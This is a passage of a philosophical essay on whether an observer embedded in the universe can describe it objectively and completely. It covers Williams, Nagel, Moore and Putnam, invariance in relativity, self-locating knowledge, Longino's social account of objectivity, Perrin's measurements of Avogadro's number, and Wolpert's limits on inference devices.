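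They accept the physics but doubt that it explains our experience. They argue that we could never have collected and processed all the information within reach anyway, so learning that the task is impossible in principle adds little. Rovelli notes that the argument would fail inside a perfectly isolated box, or in a suitably closed universe, where the past of a single point could contain enough information to fix its future. He also thinks the argument does not resolve the main puzzle, because in a deterministic theory the full data about a region allow only one outcome, even if someone gathers them much later. Ismael answers that, under relativity, the idea that distant events had "already" fixed the choice has no legitimate meaning. She grants that, looking back, it seems that things could not have gone otherwise, and she leaves this as "a puzzling fact".

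The relativity argument has little to do with self-reference, since it applies equally to a camera on a tripod, which doesn't model anything or make decisions. It shows that an observer at a particular location lacks some information. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish that interference prevents the universe from being complete.

### From "not knowable from here" to "not settled"

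In passages that Ismael quotes, the philosopher Zijian Zhu objects to the central step of her argument as a "slide" from unstable representations to representations of instability. If I think on Monday that I will have the operation and on Tuesday that I won't, why not say that I have held two opinions about one fixed piece of reality? Ismael replies that she rejects the separation between opinion and reality that this question assumes. When the piece of reality is my own representation, or depends on it, the two vary together, so I cannot treat one as fixed while I adjust the other.

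She is right that they are not independent, but things can depend on each other and both be definite. A thermostat's reading controls the heating, so the reading and the room's temperature depend on each other. The room still has a temperature at every moment, including midnight tonight. Similarly, the patient's choice on Friday may depend on every doubt she has before then. If a friend writes "she will have the operation" on Monday and seals it in an envelope, the note will still turn out to have been right or wrong.

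Zhu also worries that Ismael's reasoning would make the past unsettled too, because records decay and new ones come to light. Ismael answers that a record counts as available if any physically possible process could reveal it, even if nobody has the technology. This deals with lost archives and undiscovered fossils. But most people would say that a particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or did not, even if no process could now reveal which. In classical physics, some microscopic trace may always survive, but it would be odd if whether the dinosaur sneezed depended on that trace. If a past event can be settled without being knowable now, a future event might be too, and Ismael needs some further reason to treat them differently.

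Ismael's reason is that future events can depend on what I do now. If "settled" means "independent of what I am about to think or do", the inference is sound, and many facts about my future are not settled for me. A model I use for making decisions therefore has to leave my choice open until I make it. But if "not settled" means that there is no fact about what I will choose, the inference is unjustified. Some philosophers hold that statements about the future are neither true nor false until the time comes, but they usually rely on a theory in which reality itself grows, which Ismael rejects. She seems to intend the weaker meaning, since she writes in her reply that "what is true is what is true".

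Understood that way, the totality claim gives little support to scepticism about objectivity. It describes how facts depend on the people who model them, but those people can still model such facts correctly. During a chess game, Black decides on Black's next move, while White predicts it. After the game, both players can write down the same list of moves.

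## The view that an inside observer can describe the world as it is

Realists think a description of the universe could be independent of its author's location, just as a list of the moves in a board game doesn't depend on where either player sat. They accept that every author is somewhere inside the universe, and they try to show how the author can keep that location out of the description's content.

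### Williams and the absolute conception

Bernard Williams argued for this position in his 1978 book on Descartes. Cottingham, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, quotes the book's starting point: "Knowledge is of what is there anyway." If I know that there is milk in the fridge, the milk is there whether or not I open the door. Williams made an exception for knowledge of psychological matters, such as my own thoughts. His argument runs roughly as follows, with its central case of two observers taken from a summary in the magazine New Humanist:

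1. Two people, A and B, both know something about the world, although they represent it differently.
2. If both have knowledge, they are representing one reality that exists independently of them.
3. It must therefore be possible to form a wider conception that contains A, B and their representations, and explains how each representation relates to that reality.
4. If the wider conception has a standpoint of its own, the same demand arises for it and its rivals.
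5. Only a conception that doesn't depend on any particular standpoint, the absolute conception, fully meets the demand.

*Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (Putnam, 1992) illustrates the idea with an example. Elmer is standing on a hill and Ermintrude is below him, so each looks tiny to the other. A description of their sizes and positions, together with the laws of optics, explains both views without favouring either.

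Williams meant the absolute conception to be a view from inside the world, since it has to account for the people who form it. He also wanted it to explain why some people are mistaken.

Williams saw a difficulty, however. If "the world as it is anyway" means only whatever our representations represent, the phrase gives us no information about the world. But if we fill in the details, we seem only to produce another representation, with nothing outside it to show that it is the right one. Descartes relied on God to guarantee that our clearest ideas match reality. Williams had no such guarantee, so he looked for differences among the ideas we already have. Creatures with other senses might have no use for "green", but they could still measure mass and electric charge. He proposed that the absolute conception is the one that any competent investigators could reach, however much they differed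 from us, and that they would agree on it because it describes how things are. This explanation of the agreement is essential because people can also agree on something false, as five diners may agree on their bill because they all copied the same wrong total.

Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, makes only a modest claim for an absolute conception. He denies that it would be better than others for every purpose, since people trying to understand their own lives need concepts from their own culture and history. He also thinks it very doubtful that we could know we had an absolute conception even if we did. But he rejects the inference that all our conceptions are equally local because they are all ours. That inference has the same gap that Stove found in arguments of this kind.

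The proposal also doesn't require a single correct set of concepts. In *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, Moore (2009) borrows an analogy from the philosopher W. V. Quine. To find the diameter of a solid sphere, we can grip it with callipers, or run a tape around it and divide by π. Two scientific theories might similarly describe the same world in terms that can't be translated into each other. Moore denies that this gives them different points of view, because a physicist can use either theory to explain what makes the other true. On Williams's view, ethical concepts work differently. If one society prizes chastity and another has no such concept, someone who wants to explain how both acquired their ethical knowledge has to step back from both outlooks and do history or anthropology.

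The third step of the argument is the weakest, because A may know about the milk even if no creature could ever form the wider conception. Williams needs only a possibility in principle, so his argument makes the aim of an absolute conception reasonable without showing that anyone inside the world can achieve it. The wider conception also need not be very wide, since explaining how A and B see the milk requires describing the kitchen and its occupants but not the whole universe. A description can be free of a standpoint without being complete, a distinction Ismael also relies on.

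### Nagel and degrees of objectivity

In *The limits of objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1980) treats objectivity as a method in which we detach ourselves from a particular viewpoint to form a more comprehensive conception with no centre. We can detach ourselves more or less, so objectivity comes in degrees, and no one has to reach the absolute conception. For example, a woman in a valley sees the sun disappear at four o'clock, while her brother on the ridge can still see it at five. An account of the hill and the Earth's rotation explains both observations and is more objective than either, and she can work it out without leaving the valley. On this view, the sceptic is right that we can't step outside the universe, but that doesn't stop us from becoming more objective.

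Nagel thinks the method eventually leaves something out. In his 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat, he argued that we could learn everything about a bat's sonar without learning what using it feels like for the bat. We understand a hill better by discounting how it looks from our window. An experience, however, exists only from the point of view of whoever has it, so discounting that point of view takes us further from understanding it. Nagel concludes that a realistic account of the world must include subjective points of view that resist reduction to the physical description. He finds a similar limit in ethics. Everyone may have a reason to relieve a climber's pain, but her reason to reach the summit comes from her own ambitions.

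If Nagel is right, physics is incomplete, but that doesn't support the perspective claim. The problem is more serious for Williams, who wanted the absolute conception to explain how local viewpoints are possible. It would have to explain how a bat comes to have a point of view at all.

### Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam denied that we can sort our language into words that describe the world as it is anyway and words that reflect only what our concepts add. Williams understandably read him as arguing that no description shows the world as it is, because every description uses concepts and the concepts are ours. Williams replied that he had never hoped to describe the world without concepts, only to find concepts that depend as little as possible on the peculiarities of the people using them.

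That is a good reply to the simple version of the objection. In 2006 astronomers changed the definition of "planet", and the number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight, although Pluto itself stayed the same. People decide what counts as a planet, but once they have decided, they can't also decide how many there are.

In *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, Putnam (2001) said this had never been his objection. He doubted that the concepts of physics could describe everything, and his main example was meaning. Quine had argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether "Tabitha" refers to his cat or to the universe minus his cat. We can make the second reading work, absurd as it seems, by adjusting the other words. If "is asleep" applies to whatever is the universe minus a sleeping thing, "Tabitha is asleep" is true on the second reading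 exactly when it is true on the first.

Williams took such arguments seriously. He wrote that, if they are right, there are no fully determinate facts about what people are thinking of, and he thought it obvious that nobody could reduce reference to physics. Yet he defined the absolute conception as what different investigators would come to believe. Putnam replied that if what someone believes depends on how we choose to interpret them, then so does whether two species believe the same thing. The absolute conception would then exist only from our own perspective, which is not what Williams wanted.

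Williams had already distinguished between using words that refer to things and explaining how they refer. An absolute conception only has to use such words. A sea chart can show every rock in the right place without explaining how charts represent rocks. Putnam answers that the words of physics must still objectively refer to something, and that this is a fact about meaning. Most realists would agree, and could simply reject Quine's conclusion about Tabitha. Williams couldn't do this so easily, because he had taken it so seriously.

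Williams's demand that the conception explain itself is harder to defend. Putnam points out that we could at best use physics to predict that certain marks and noises will occur, not to show that they describe anything. Williams seems to have seen the problem, because he later wrote that the conception would help to explain "to us", though not necessarily to alien investigators, how we are able to grasp it. He thereby concedes that we would need our own local understanding of thought and language as well as physics. So physics may be unable to explain, in its own terms, how an embedded observer models the world. This problem doesn't affect the more modest aim of describing rocks, stars and bodies from no particular standpoint.

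Putnam also thought that Williams drew the line between absolute and local in the wrong place. Williams treated colour as local because it depends on our eyes. Putnam favours an analysis on which a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. On this analysis, a colour-blind person who sees that surface as grey is mistaken about it. If this is right, more of our everyday description of the world is independent of our standpoint than Williams supposed.

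### Moore's defence

A. W. Moore accepts that we produce our representations from a point of view but denies that what they represent must also be from one. Jacobs and Read explain his definition in *Relationalism versus realism*. A representation is anything that is true or false because of its content, and it is absolute if we can combine it with any other representation "by simple addition", usually by putting "and" between them. Suppose someone truly says on Monday, "It is raining today", and someone else truly says on Tuesday, "It is not raining today". Joining the two sentences produces a contradiction, so they are not absolute. If a chemist writes on Monday that every hydrogen atom has one proton, we can add her sentence to any other truth, because its meaning does not depend on the day she wrote it.

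Moore argues that absolute representations, which are from no point of view, are possible. He starts from the premise that the same reality makes all true representations true. He thinks this premise means nothing unless someone could, in principle, produce a representation that shows how reality does this. The accounts for different representations must also fit together into one conception. He argues that this conception can't share a standpoint with any of the representations it explains, because it has to be detached enough to explain those from incompatible standpoints too. It must therefore be from no point of view.

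Jacobs and Read accept the earlier steps but note that these establish only a unified conception, which might still have a standpoint. On Monday I can say, "It is raining today and it will be dry tomorrow." This accounts for both what I would say about the weather on Monday and what I would say on Tuesday, but I am still speaking from Monday's standpoint. Moore needs to show that I could also give up that standpoint. I can do so here by using dates, but one example doesn't show that it is always possible.

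Dates still depend partly on a standpoint, because a calendar counts from a particular event. Moore, in *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, agrees with his critics that nobody can refer to a particular thing, such as the Earth, except from some point of view. He suggests that we can still convey that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun by saying that *any* planet of a certain kind is that far from a star of a certain kind, with the kinds specific enough to fit the Earth and the Sun. It wouldn't be enough to say this of *some* such planet, because that planet might not be the Earth. The absolute description doesn't have to mention the Earth, as long as it implies the fact about the Earth.

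The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that Moore had made objectivity much too difficult. In *Cats Whiskers*, his London Review of Books review of Moore's book on points of view, he blamed this on the theory that what we mean always depends on our whole outlook. Fodor argued that to say his cat has long whiskers, he needs only to represent the cat, the whiskers and the fact that the cat has them. He found this more obvious than any general theory of meaning. He also objected to treating "it is raining" as subjective. Its content depends on where and when someone says it, but there is a plain fact about whether it is raining there. This helps to explain why so many ordinary claims seem objective even though their wording reflects the speaker's location.

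### Objectivity as invariance

To separate what they describe from where they describe it, physicists compare descriptions from different standpoints and look for what stays the same. A transformation is a rule that converts one observer's description into another's, and a quantity is invariant if the transformation leaves it unchanged. In *Symmetry* (1952), the mathematician Hermann Weyl equated objectivity with invariance. In a 1953 essay, the physicist Max Born explained the idea with a cardboard disc that casts shadows on a wall. Turning the disc makes its shadow a wider or narrower ellipse, but if a distant lamp shines straight at the wall, the longest diameter of every shadow equals the diameter of the disc. Born compared many physical measurements to shadows and thought invariants were the best guide to what casts them.

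The theory of relativity provides the standard example. Suppose that a spaceship passes the Earth and later passes a star. We measure time in years and distance in light-years, so that the speed of light, *c*, is 1. For observers on Earth, the two events are 5 years and 3 light-years apart, so the ship is moving at 3/5 = 0.6 of the speed of light. To find the separations for an observer on board, we use the Lorentz transformation for a speed *v*:

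*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*) / √(1 − *v*²)

*x*′ = (*x* − *vt*) / √(1 − *v*²)

With *v* = 0.6, the square root is 0.8, which gives

*t*′ = (5 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 4

*x*′ = (3 − 3) / 0.8 = 0.

For the observer on board, the events are 4 years apart and happen in the same place, just outside the window. The two observers disagree about both time and distance, and neither is mistaken. But they agree on the squared interval, *t*² − *x*². A third observer, travelling at 0.6 times the speed of light in the opposite direction, gets the same value.

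| Observer | Time between events | Distance between events | Squared interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| On the ship | 4 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Moving the opposite way | 8.5 | 7.5 | 72.25 − 56.25 = 16 |

The numbers always work out this way, because

(*t* − *vx*)² − (*x* − *vt*)² = (1 − *v*²)(*t*² − *x*²),

and dividing by 1 − *v*² leaves *t*² − *x*².

These observers and their clocks and rulers are all part of the universe, and each observer can calculate what the others will measure. Even the quantities they measure differently are not subjective. The crew can agree that the events are 5 years apart *relative to the Earth*, just as two people facing each other can agree that the door is on one person's left and the other's right.

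The philosopher Robert Nozick developed this into a general account of objectivity in *Invariances* (2001). He argued that a fact is more objective if it stays the same under a wider range of transformations. He thought this also explained why different people can discover objective facts and agree on them. But his account depends on choosing the right transformations. Before Einstein, physicists would have counted the time between two events as invariant, because they assumed that it didn't depend on the observer's motion. We may be making similar mistakes about which features of our descriptions depend on us, but physicists found this one from inside the universe, so we can find such mistakes.

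A more serious problem would arise if no suitable transformation existed. The energy of a gravitational field has seemed to be such a case, because the usual expression for it doesn't convert properly from one set of coordinates to another. Jacobs and Read (2025) argue in *Absolute representations and modern physics* that the right formulation of the physics does give an absolute description.

Jacobs and Read find a harder case in Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a quantum state describes one system only relative to another. In its original form, as they interpret it, Alice may find that a particle's spin is up while, relative to Bob, she tells him it is down. Neither is wrong, and no rule like the Lorentz transformation connects their accounts. Jacobs and Read argue that this version abandons the idea of one reality behind both. Emily Adlam and Rovelli later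 added a principle that Bob will find the result Alice recorded, but Jacobs and Read think this leads back to quantum states that are not relative to anyone. Someone who accepts the original version therefore has a reason to reject Moore's argument at its first step. But the relational interpretation is one of several, and being inside the universe doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it.

### Knowing which observer one is

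Someone could know every invariant in the universe and still not know who, where or when they are. Knowledge of this second kind is called self-locating. In a 1979 essay, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker as he went up and down the aisles, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought "*I* am making a mess". Knowing that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't necessarily have stopped him either, because he could have forgotten that he was John Perry.

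In 1979, David Lewis imagined two gods who know everything about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. Laplace's demon doesn't have this problem because it is outside the world it describes. A demon inside the universe might know where every atom was and still not know which atoms were its own.

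One view is that the gods are missing a fact. If the god on the tallest mountain found out who he was, he would learn something true, and it is natural to suppose that anything true we learn is a fact. The complete description didn't include this fact, so there must be facts that exist only from a point of view. Some philosophers say the same about time. Moore, who disagrees with them, explains that on their view people can convey the fact that it is humid today only today. If they say "It was humid yesterday" tomorrow, they will convey a different fact. On this view, reality "fractures into different temporal worlds", each with its own facts. This would suit people who think the future is open, because an earlier world could lack details that a later one has.

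The other view is that the gods know all the facts but lack a different kind of knowledge. Perry held that two people can believe the same thing in different ways, and that how they believe it affects what they do. For Lewis, self-locating knowledge is ascribing a property to oneself. The god who learns who he is comes to think of himself as living on the tallest mountain, but he doesn't rule out any way the world might have been. Moore makes a similar point about time. If we had a full history of the world without words like "now", we wouldn't know what was happening now, even though the history would describe this moment's events along with all the others.

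The second view seems better. If we added "I am the god on the tallest mountain" to the gods' description, it would be true for one reader and false for the other, and both already know that the god on the tallest mountain is on the tallest mountain. We could make the first sentence a fact for one god only, but then the two would no longer live in the same world, which is a lot to accept just to explain why one of them is lost. Nagel thinks the puzzle isn't only about the meaning of "I", since it still seems remarkable that one particular person in a world without a centre should be me. But that surprise doesn't show that the description left out part of the world.

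Even so, self-locating ignorance can affect science. Thomas (2015), in *Who's looking at you?*, reports an example from the physicist Jim Hartle. Some cosmologists think the universe is so large that it contains many copies of us, in different situations. Suppose a theory implies that, out of 100 copies of a laboratory, 90 see a green light and 10 see a red one, and we see red. The theory implies that some copies see red, so to judge whether our observation counts against it, we also have to assume how likely we are to be each copy. If we are equally likely to be any of them, our chance of seeing red was 10%.

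Hartle and Mark Srednicki call this extra assumption a xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. It need not treat all copies equally. In some very large universes, most of the observers with our memories would be "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance and almost immediately disappear. If we were equally likely to be any of these observers, we should expect to vanish. Hartle thinks this is silly, and notes that if we are still here after a few minutes, we have some evidence against the assumption. Observations therefore test the theory and the distribution together, and physicists may have to change either one. If they change only the distribution, they revise which observers they think they are likely to be but keep the same theory of what the universe contains.

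## The view that objectivity lies in methods and shared criticism

Some philosophers look for objectivity in how people produce and check descriptions, rather than in the content of a description, as Williams and Moore did. They ask whether other people could find the mistakes in a theory, and whether someone using a different method would get the same result. They don't require anyone to form a conception from no point of view.

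### Theories without believers

Karl Popper thought that philosophers had wasted effort studying what it is for a person to know something. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguished physical objects and states of mind from a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments, which contains "knowledge without a knower". For example, a computer might print a table of logarithms to 50 decimal places, and each figure would be right or wrong even if nobody ever looked at it. For the table to belong to the third world, Popper required only that somebody could, in principle, understand it.

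Popper supported this with two thought experiments. In both, we lose all our machines and tools, and everyone forgets how to use them. If the libraries survive and we can still learn from them, civilisation may recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, recovery will take many thousands of years. An opponent can reply that books matter only because they put thoughts back into people's heads. Popper's example from arithmetic is harder to answer. He held that people invented the counting numbers but did not choose which are prime, and anyone who says that 91 is prime is wrong, because it is 7 × 13. A scientific theory also has consequences that its author never intended and may not notice, so it contains more than its author has thought of.

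This makes it possible to test a theory while knowing nothing about who proposed it. Popper summarised the process as

*P*₁ → *TT* → *EE* → *P*₂.

Someone starts with a problem (*P*₁) and proposes a tentative theory (*TT*). Critics eliminate errors (*EE*) by argument and experiment, and their work raises new problems (*P*₂). "Objective" does not mean "true" here, since the third world also contains false theories. The process also needs critics, and *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled their creative role with the independence of knowledge. If criticism makes science objective, it matters who the critics are.

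### Critics with different assumptions

Helen Longino begins with a gap between data and theories. Suppose that people who take afternoon naps live longer. A doctor who assumes that rest protects the heart will count this as evidence for napping. An economist who assumes that only comfortable people have time to nap will count it as evidence about wealth. They have the same data, and each may find the assumption too obvious to mention. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino argues that criticism from people with other points of view limits the influence of such assumptions. She sets four conditions for a community whose consensus can count as knowledge:

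- It has publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Merely tolerating dissent is not enough.
- It has publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories, and people can criticise and change those standards too.
- Intellectual authority is equal, so that consensus results from a discussion representing all relevant perspectives and not from political or economic power.

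The last condition does not give a novice the same authority as an expert on every subject. But it seems to favour having as many perspectives as possible. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks asks whether a community would then have to cultivate Nazi race scientists. The usual answer is no, because such people ignore criticism and so fail the second condition. Hicks thinks this answer misses what is wrong with them, and that their odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. If Hicks is right, a community needs moral judgement as well as rules of debate to decide whom to include.

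The social sciences seem harder to study objectively, because an economist belongs to an economy and a sociologist to a society. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, no relation to Thomas, answered this worry in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He agreed that social scientists' values influence which questions they study, but noted that the same is true of physiologists. He also distinguished judging that something meets a standard from approving of it. A vet who calls a dog anaemic is describing its blood, and saying that the dog would be better off without anaemia is a separate judgement. Unconscious bias is harder to deal with, but Nagel pointed out that we can identify it only if we can tell biased work from less biased work. His remedy was for researchers with different commitments to criticise one another's work.

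This is a good answer to the claim that membership alone rules out objectivity. However, critics may still miss a bias, particularly one they all share, and Longino likewise says that discussion cannot eliminate background assumptions altogether. It also does not address the problem of economists whose published forecasts change the economy, since a forecast can do that even if the economist is unbiased.

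### Perspectival realism

Ronald Giere thought that even the best scientific theories describe the world only from a perspective. Massimi (2017), in *Perspectivism*, explains that Giere modelled this view on colour vision. The colours people see depend on surfaces, light and human eyes, and Giere argued that measurements similarly depend on both the thing measured and the instrument. He extended the idea to theories, arguing that Newton's laws define one perspective and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism define another. For Giere, a physicist may say that the world seems to be roughly a certain way *according to a highly confirmed theory*, but nobody is entitled to leave out that qualification.

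He also wrote that claims to truth are always relative to a perspective, which sounds like relativism. It seems to imply that the Sun went round the Earth for Ptolemy and the Earth went round the Sun for Copernicus. Other versions of perspectivism avoid this but risk being no different from ordinary realism. If we say that a rubber ball is bouncy from one perspective and brittle from another, the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty would reply that it bounces at room temperature and shatters when very cold, and that both are ordinary facts about rubber. Margaret Morrison raises the opposite worry about nuclear physics, which has some thirty models of the nucleus that contradict one another. If physicists use whichever model suits the task, they are treating the models as tools and have not learned what a nucleus is like.

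Massimi replies that these difficulties come from confusing how we know about the world with what is true of it. In her version of perspectival realism, perspectives provide the standards by which people justify their claims, but a claim is true only if it corresponds to the facts, which do not depend on a perspective. Ancient astronomers explained the motions of the planets with crystalline spheres, which never existed but satisfied many of the astronomers' standards at the time. Later astronomers found that the spheres failed by those same standards, which included agreement with astronomical data.

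Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Perspectival Realism*, a review of Massimi's 2022 book, quotes her as saying that truth is ultimately correspondence with the world and that only justification is perspectival. This answers the charge of relativism, but it makes the other charge, that her view differs little from ordinary realism, more pressing, because most realists already accept that scientists use the instruments and standards of their time. One difference is that Massimi now defends realism about phenomena, not about theories or unobservable entities. Atoms are an interesting case for this position because in 1900 nobody could observe one and some eminent scientists doubted that they existed.

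### Counting molecules

Avogadro's number, *N*, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, such as 18 grams of water. Its modern value is about 60.2 × 10²². The French physicist Jean Perrin measured it using Brownian motion.

Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, Perrin (1910) reasoned that tiny grains in water should thin out the same way but over a much shorter distance, because they are much heavier than air molecules. He made the grains from gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolour paint. To count them as they moved, he narrowed the microscope's field of view with a pinhole until he could see no more than five or six at once. After 13,000 counts, he found concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12 at four levels, each 30 thousandths of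 a millimetre above the last. The concentration roughly halved at each step, whereas air thins by half over about 6 kilometres.

If a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, then

(*RT*/*N*) ln(*n*₀/*n*) = (4/3)π*a*³(Δ − δ)*gh*,

where *n*₀ and *n* are the concentrations at two levels a height *h* apart, *a* is the radius of a grain, Δ − δ is the difference in density between the grains and the water, *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the gas constant and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Perrin could measure everything except *N*. The radius was 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre, the density difference was 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, and the temperature was 20 °C. With only the top and bottom counts, the equation gives *N* ≈ 71 × 10²². Perrin's own result was 70.5 × 10²².

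Radium gives a completely different method. A gram of it emits about 34 billion helium atoms a second, which the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted from the electrical pulses they caused in a detector. Over a year, the gram produces about 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas. Dividing the number of atoms emitted in a year by this volume, and multiplying by the 22,400 cubic centimetres that the standard amount of a gas occupies, gives 62 × 10²² atoms in that amount. A similar experiment with polonium gave 65 × 10²².

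Perrin later compared thirteen values, including these:

| What the experimenters measured | *N* (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| How grains thin out with height | 68.3 |
| How far grains wander | 68.8 |
| Spectrum of radiation from a hot body | 64 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Helium from radioactive substances | 64 |

The full set ranged from 60 to 75. If there were no such number, it would be a remarkable coincidence for experiments on resin, radiant heat and radium to agree so closely.

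### Agreement between people and agreement between methods

Perrin's argument depends on how his methods are related, not on how many physicists accepted his results. Douglas allows for this distinction by sorting her eight senses of "objectivity" by what we examine. If we examine how people interact with the world, a result may be objective because several methods lead to it, or because people can reliably use it to do something else, as they use electrons to produce images in a microscope. If we examine a person's reasoning, we may require her not to let her wishes replace evidence, to exclude values altogether, or to take a balanced position among them. If we examine a group, we may ask whether anyone who follows its procedure gets the same answer, whether competent observers agree when polled, or whether they agree after arguing with one another.

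Worley equates objectivity with agreement, which is closest to the poll. But a hundred people may agree because they all read the same faulty thermometer. One person can check a temperature with three instruments that work in different ways, and in Douglas's terms she then has convergence without consensus.

The difference is easy to express mathematically. Suppose that *n* measurements each have an independent error of typical size *σ*, and that they also share an error of size *b*. The typical error of their average is

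√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*).

If *σ* is 10 and *b* is 5, a single measurement is typically off by about 11. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces this to about 5, but taking more can't bring it below 5, because averaging reduces the independent errors but not the shared error *b*.

Perrin's thirteen values were not fully independent. He calculated *N* both from helium and from the rate at which radium disappears, using the same count of 34 billion atoms a second, so a mistake in the count would affect both values. The methods based on grains all assume that grains and molecules have the same average energy. Eleven of the thirteen values are higher than the modern one, and the average is about 10% too high. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least eleven values being too high would have been only about 1%. Some errors were therefore probably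 shared, or tended to go the same way for other reasons.

Nevertheless, the methods had no single weakness in common that could easily explain their agreement. Perrin also looked for weaknesses within a method. He measured the radius of his grains in two ways, once using a standard law for how fast small spheres fall through a fluid, and once without that law, by finding how many grains a known volume contained. The results were 0.213 and 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre. Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories*, adds that some of the ways of finding *N* were independent in history as well as theory, so their inventors were less likely to have steered them towards the same answer.

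Philosophers disagree about what this agreement proves. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that each calculation relies on the theory of moving molecules. In his view, Perrin showed how to determine the theory's quantities by measurement and get consistent answers, which a good theory needs whether or not its atoms exist. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories* (2020) holds that the agreement also supports the assumptions behind the calculations. That seems right, because we would not expect a badly mistaken assumption about resin grains to produce the value obtained from radium. The theory did not guarantee consistent answers, either. Van Fraassen himself describes how the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas wanted to erase the word "atom" from science after his measurements of mercury and sulphur vapour led to inconsistent atomic weights.

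The agreement supports the claim that matter comes in separate units, with roughly 60 or 70 × 10²² of them in the standard amount. It gives much less support to the details of Perrin's models, which treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic balls. Even someone who agrees with van Fraassen about atoms has no reason to think the number depends on who measures it.

### How much this view concedes

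Philosophers who locate objectivity in methods concede that every experiment has an experimenter, that every community judges evidence by inherited standards, and that nobody can compare a theory with the world without using some method. They also cannot rule out an error that affects every method humans will ever use. But the mere possibility of such an error doesn't establish the perspective claim. When independent methods agree, a defender of the claim needs to identify something the methods share that could have produced the agreement.

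Better methods do not refute the incompleteness claim. Perrin could publish any value for *N* without changing the number of molecules, but the computer asked whether its next answer will be "no" affects the fact by answering. Another computer could answer correctly. But if a scientific community adopts a rule for choosing which member to believe on each question, and publishes the chosen answers, it becomes a single answerer and faces the same problem when asked whether its published answer to that very question will be "no". Popper, who did much to separate theories from the people who hold them, also argued that no predictor could foresee all of its own future.

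## Can a device inside the universe answer every question about it?

People use telescopes, weather computers and diaries in much the same way. They set the device up, have a question in mind, and get an answer that may be right or wrong. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, calls anything with this structure an "inference device", whether it is used to observe, predict, remember or control. He proves that no inference device can answer every question about the universe that contains it, which is the most precise version of the incompleteness claim.

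### Histories, setups and answers

Let *U* be the set of possible histories of the universe. Each history *u* is a complete course of events that obeys the laws of physics and includes the device. Any physical variable is a function Γ of the history. For example, the history determines whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon.

A device is a pair of functions (*X*, *Y*). The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in history *u*, including the question it is set up to answer. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history. The device is inside the universe in the sense that its setup and answer are facts about the history, like the weather.

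A device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value *γ* that Γ can take, it has a setup *x* such that, in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = 1 if and only if Γ(*u*) = *γ*.

In other words, whichever value we ask about, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories. We can think of Γ as the state of a lamp, with 1 for on and 2 for off.

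| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Lamp Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | 1 (on) |
| *b* | 2 | no | 1 (on) |
| *c* | 1 | no | 2 (off) |

We use setup 1 to find out whether the lamp is on. This setup occurs in histories *a* and *c*. The device correctly answers "yes" in *a*, where the lamp is on, and "no" in *c*, where it is off. The setup alone doesn't determine the answer. Observation usually works like this, since pointing a camera at a lamp doesn't determine what the picture will show. We use setup 2 to find out whether the lamp is off. It occurs only in *b*, where the lamp is on and the device correctly answers "no". The device therefore weakly infers the state of the lamp.

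In history *b*, the device may succeed without having examined the lamp, because setup 2 never occurs when the lamp is off. Wolpert's definition counts an answer as correct even if it is right by accident. This leniency would weaken a theory of what devices can do, but it strengthens a theory of what they can't do, since a device that fails a lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

### The device's own answer

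Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer some function. To prove it, let Γ be *Y*, the device's own answer. The device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer 'no'?" In any history with that setup, we would have

*Y*(*u*) = 1 if and only if *Y*(*u*) = −1,

which is impossible. In the table, the correct answers to this question are "no" in *a* and "yes" in *b* and *c*, and the device gives the opposite answer every time.

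This is a diagonal argument, but the question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic, that different histories never merge, and that the device must answer at 11 o'clock. Take every possible state of the universe at 11 in which the device answers "yes", and use the laws to work out what each one becomes by noon. Call this set of noon states *V*. Ask the device, "Will the universe be outside *V* at noon?" If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside *V*. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside *V*. The device is wrong either way, even though *V* is just a set of arrangements of matter and the device may have no information that the question concerns its own answer.

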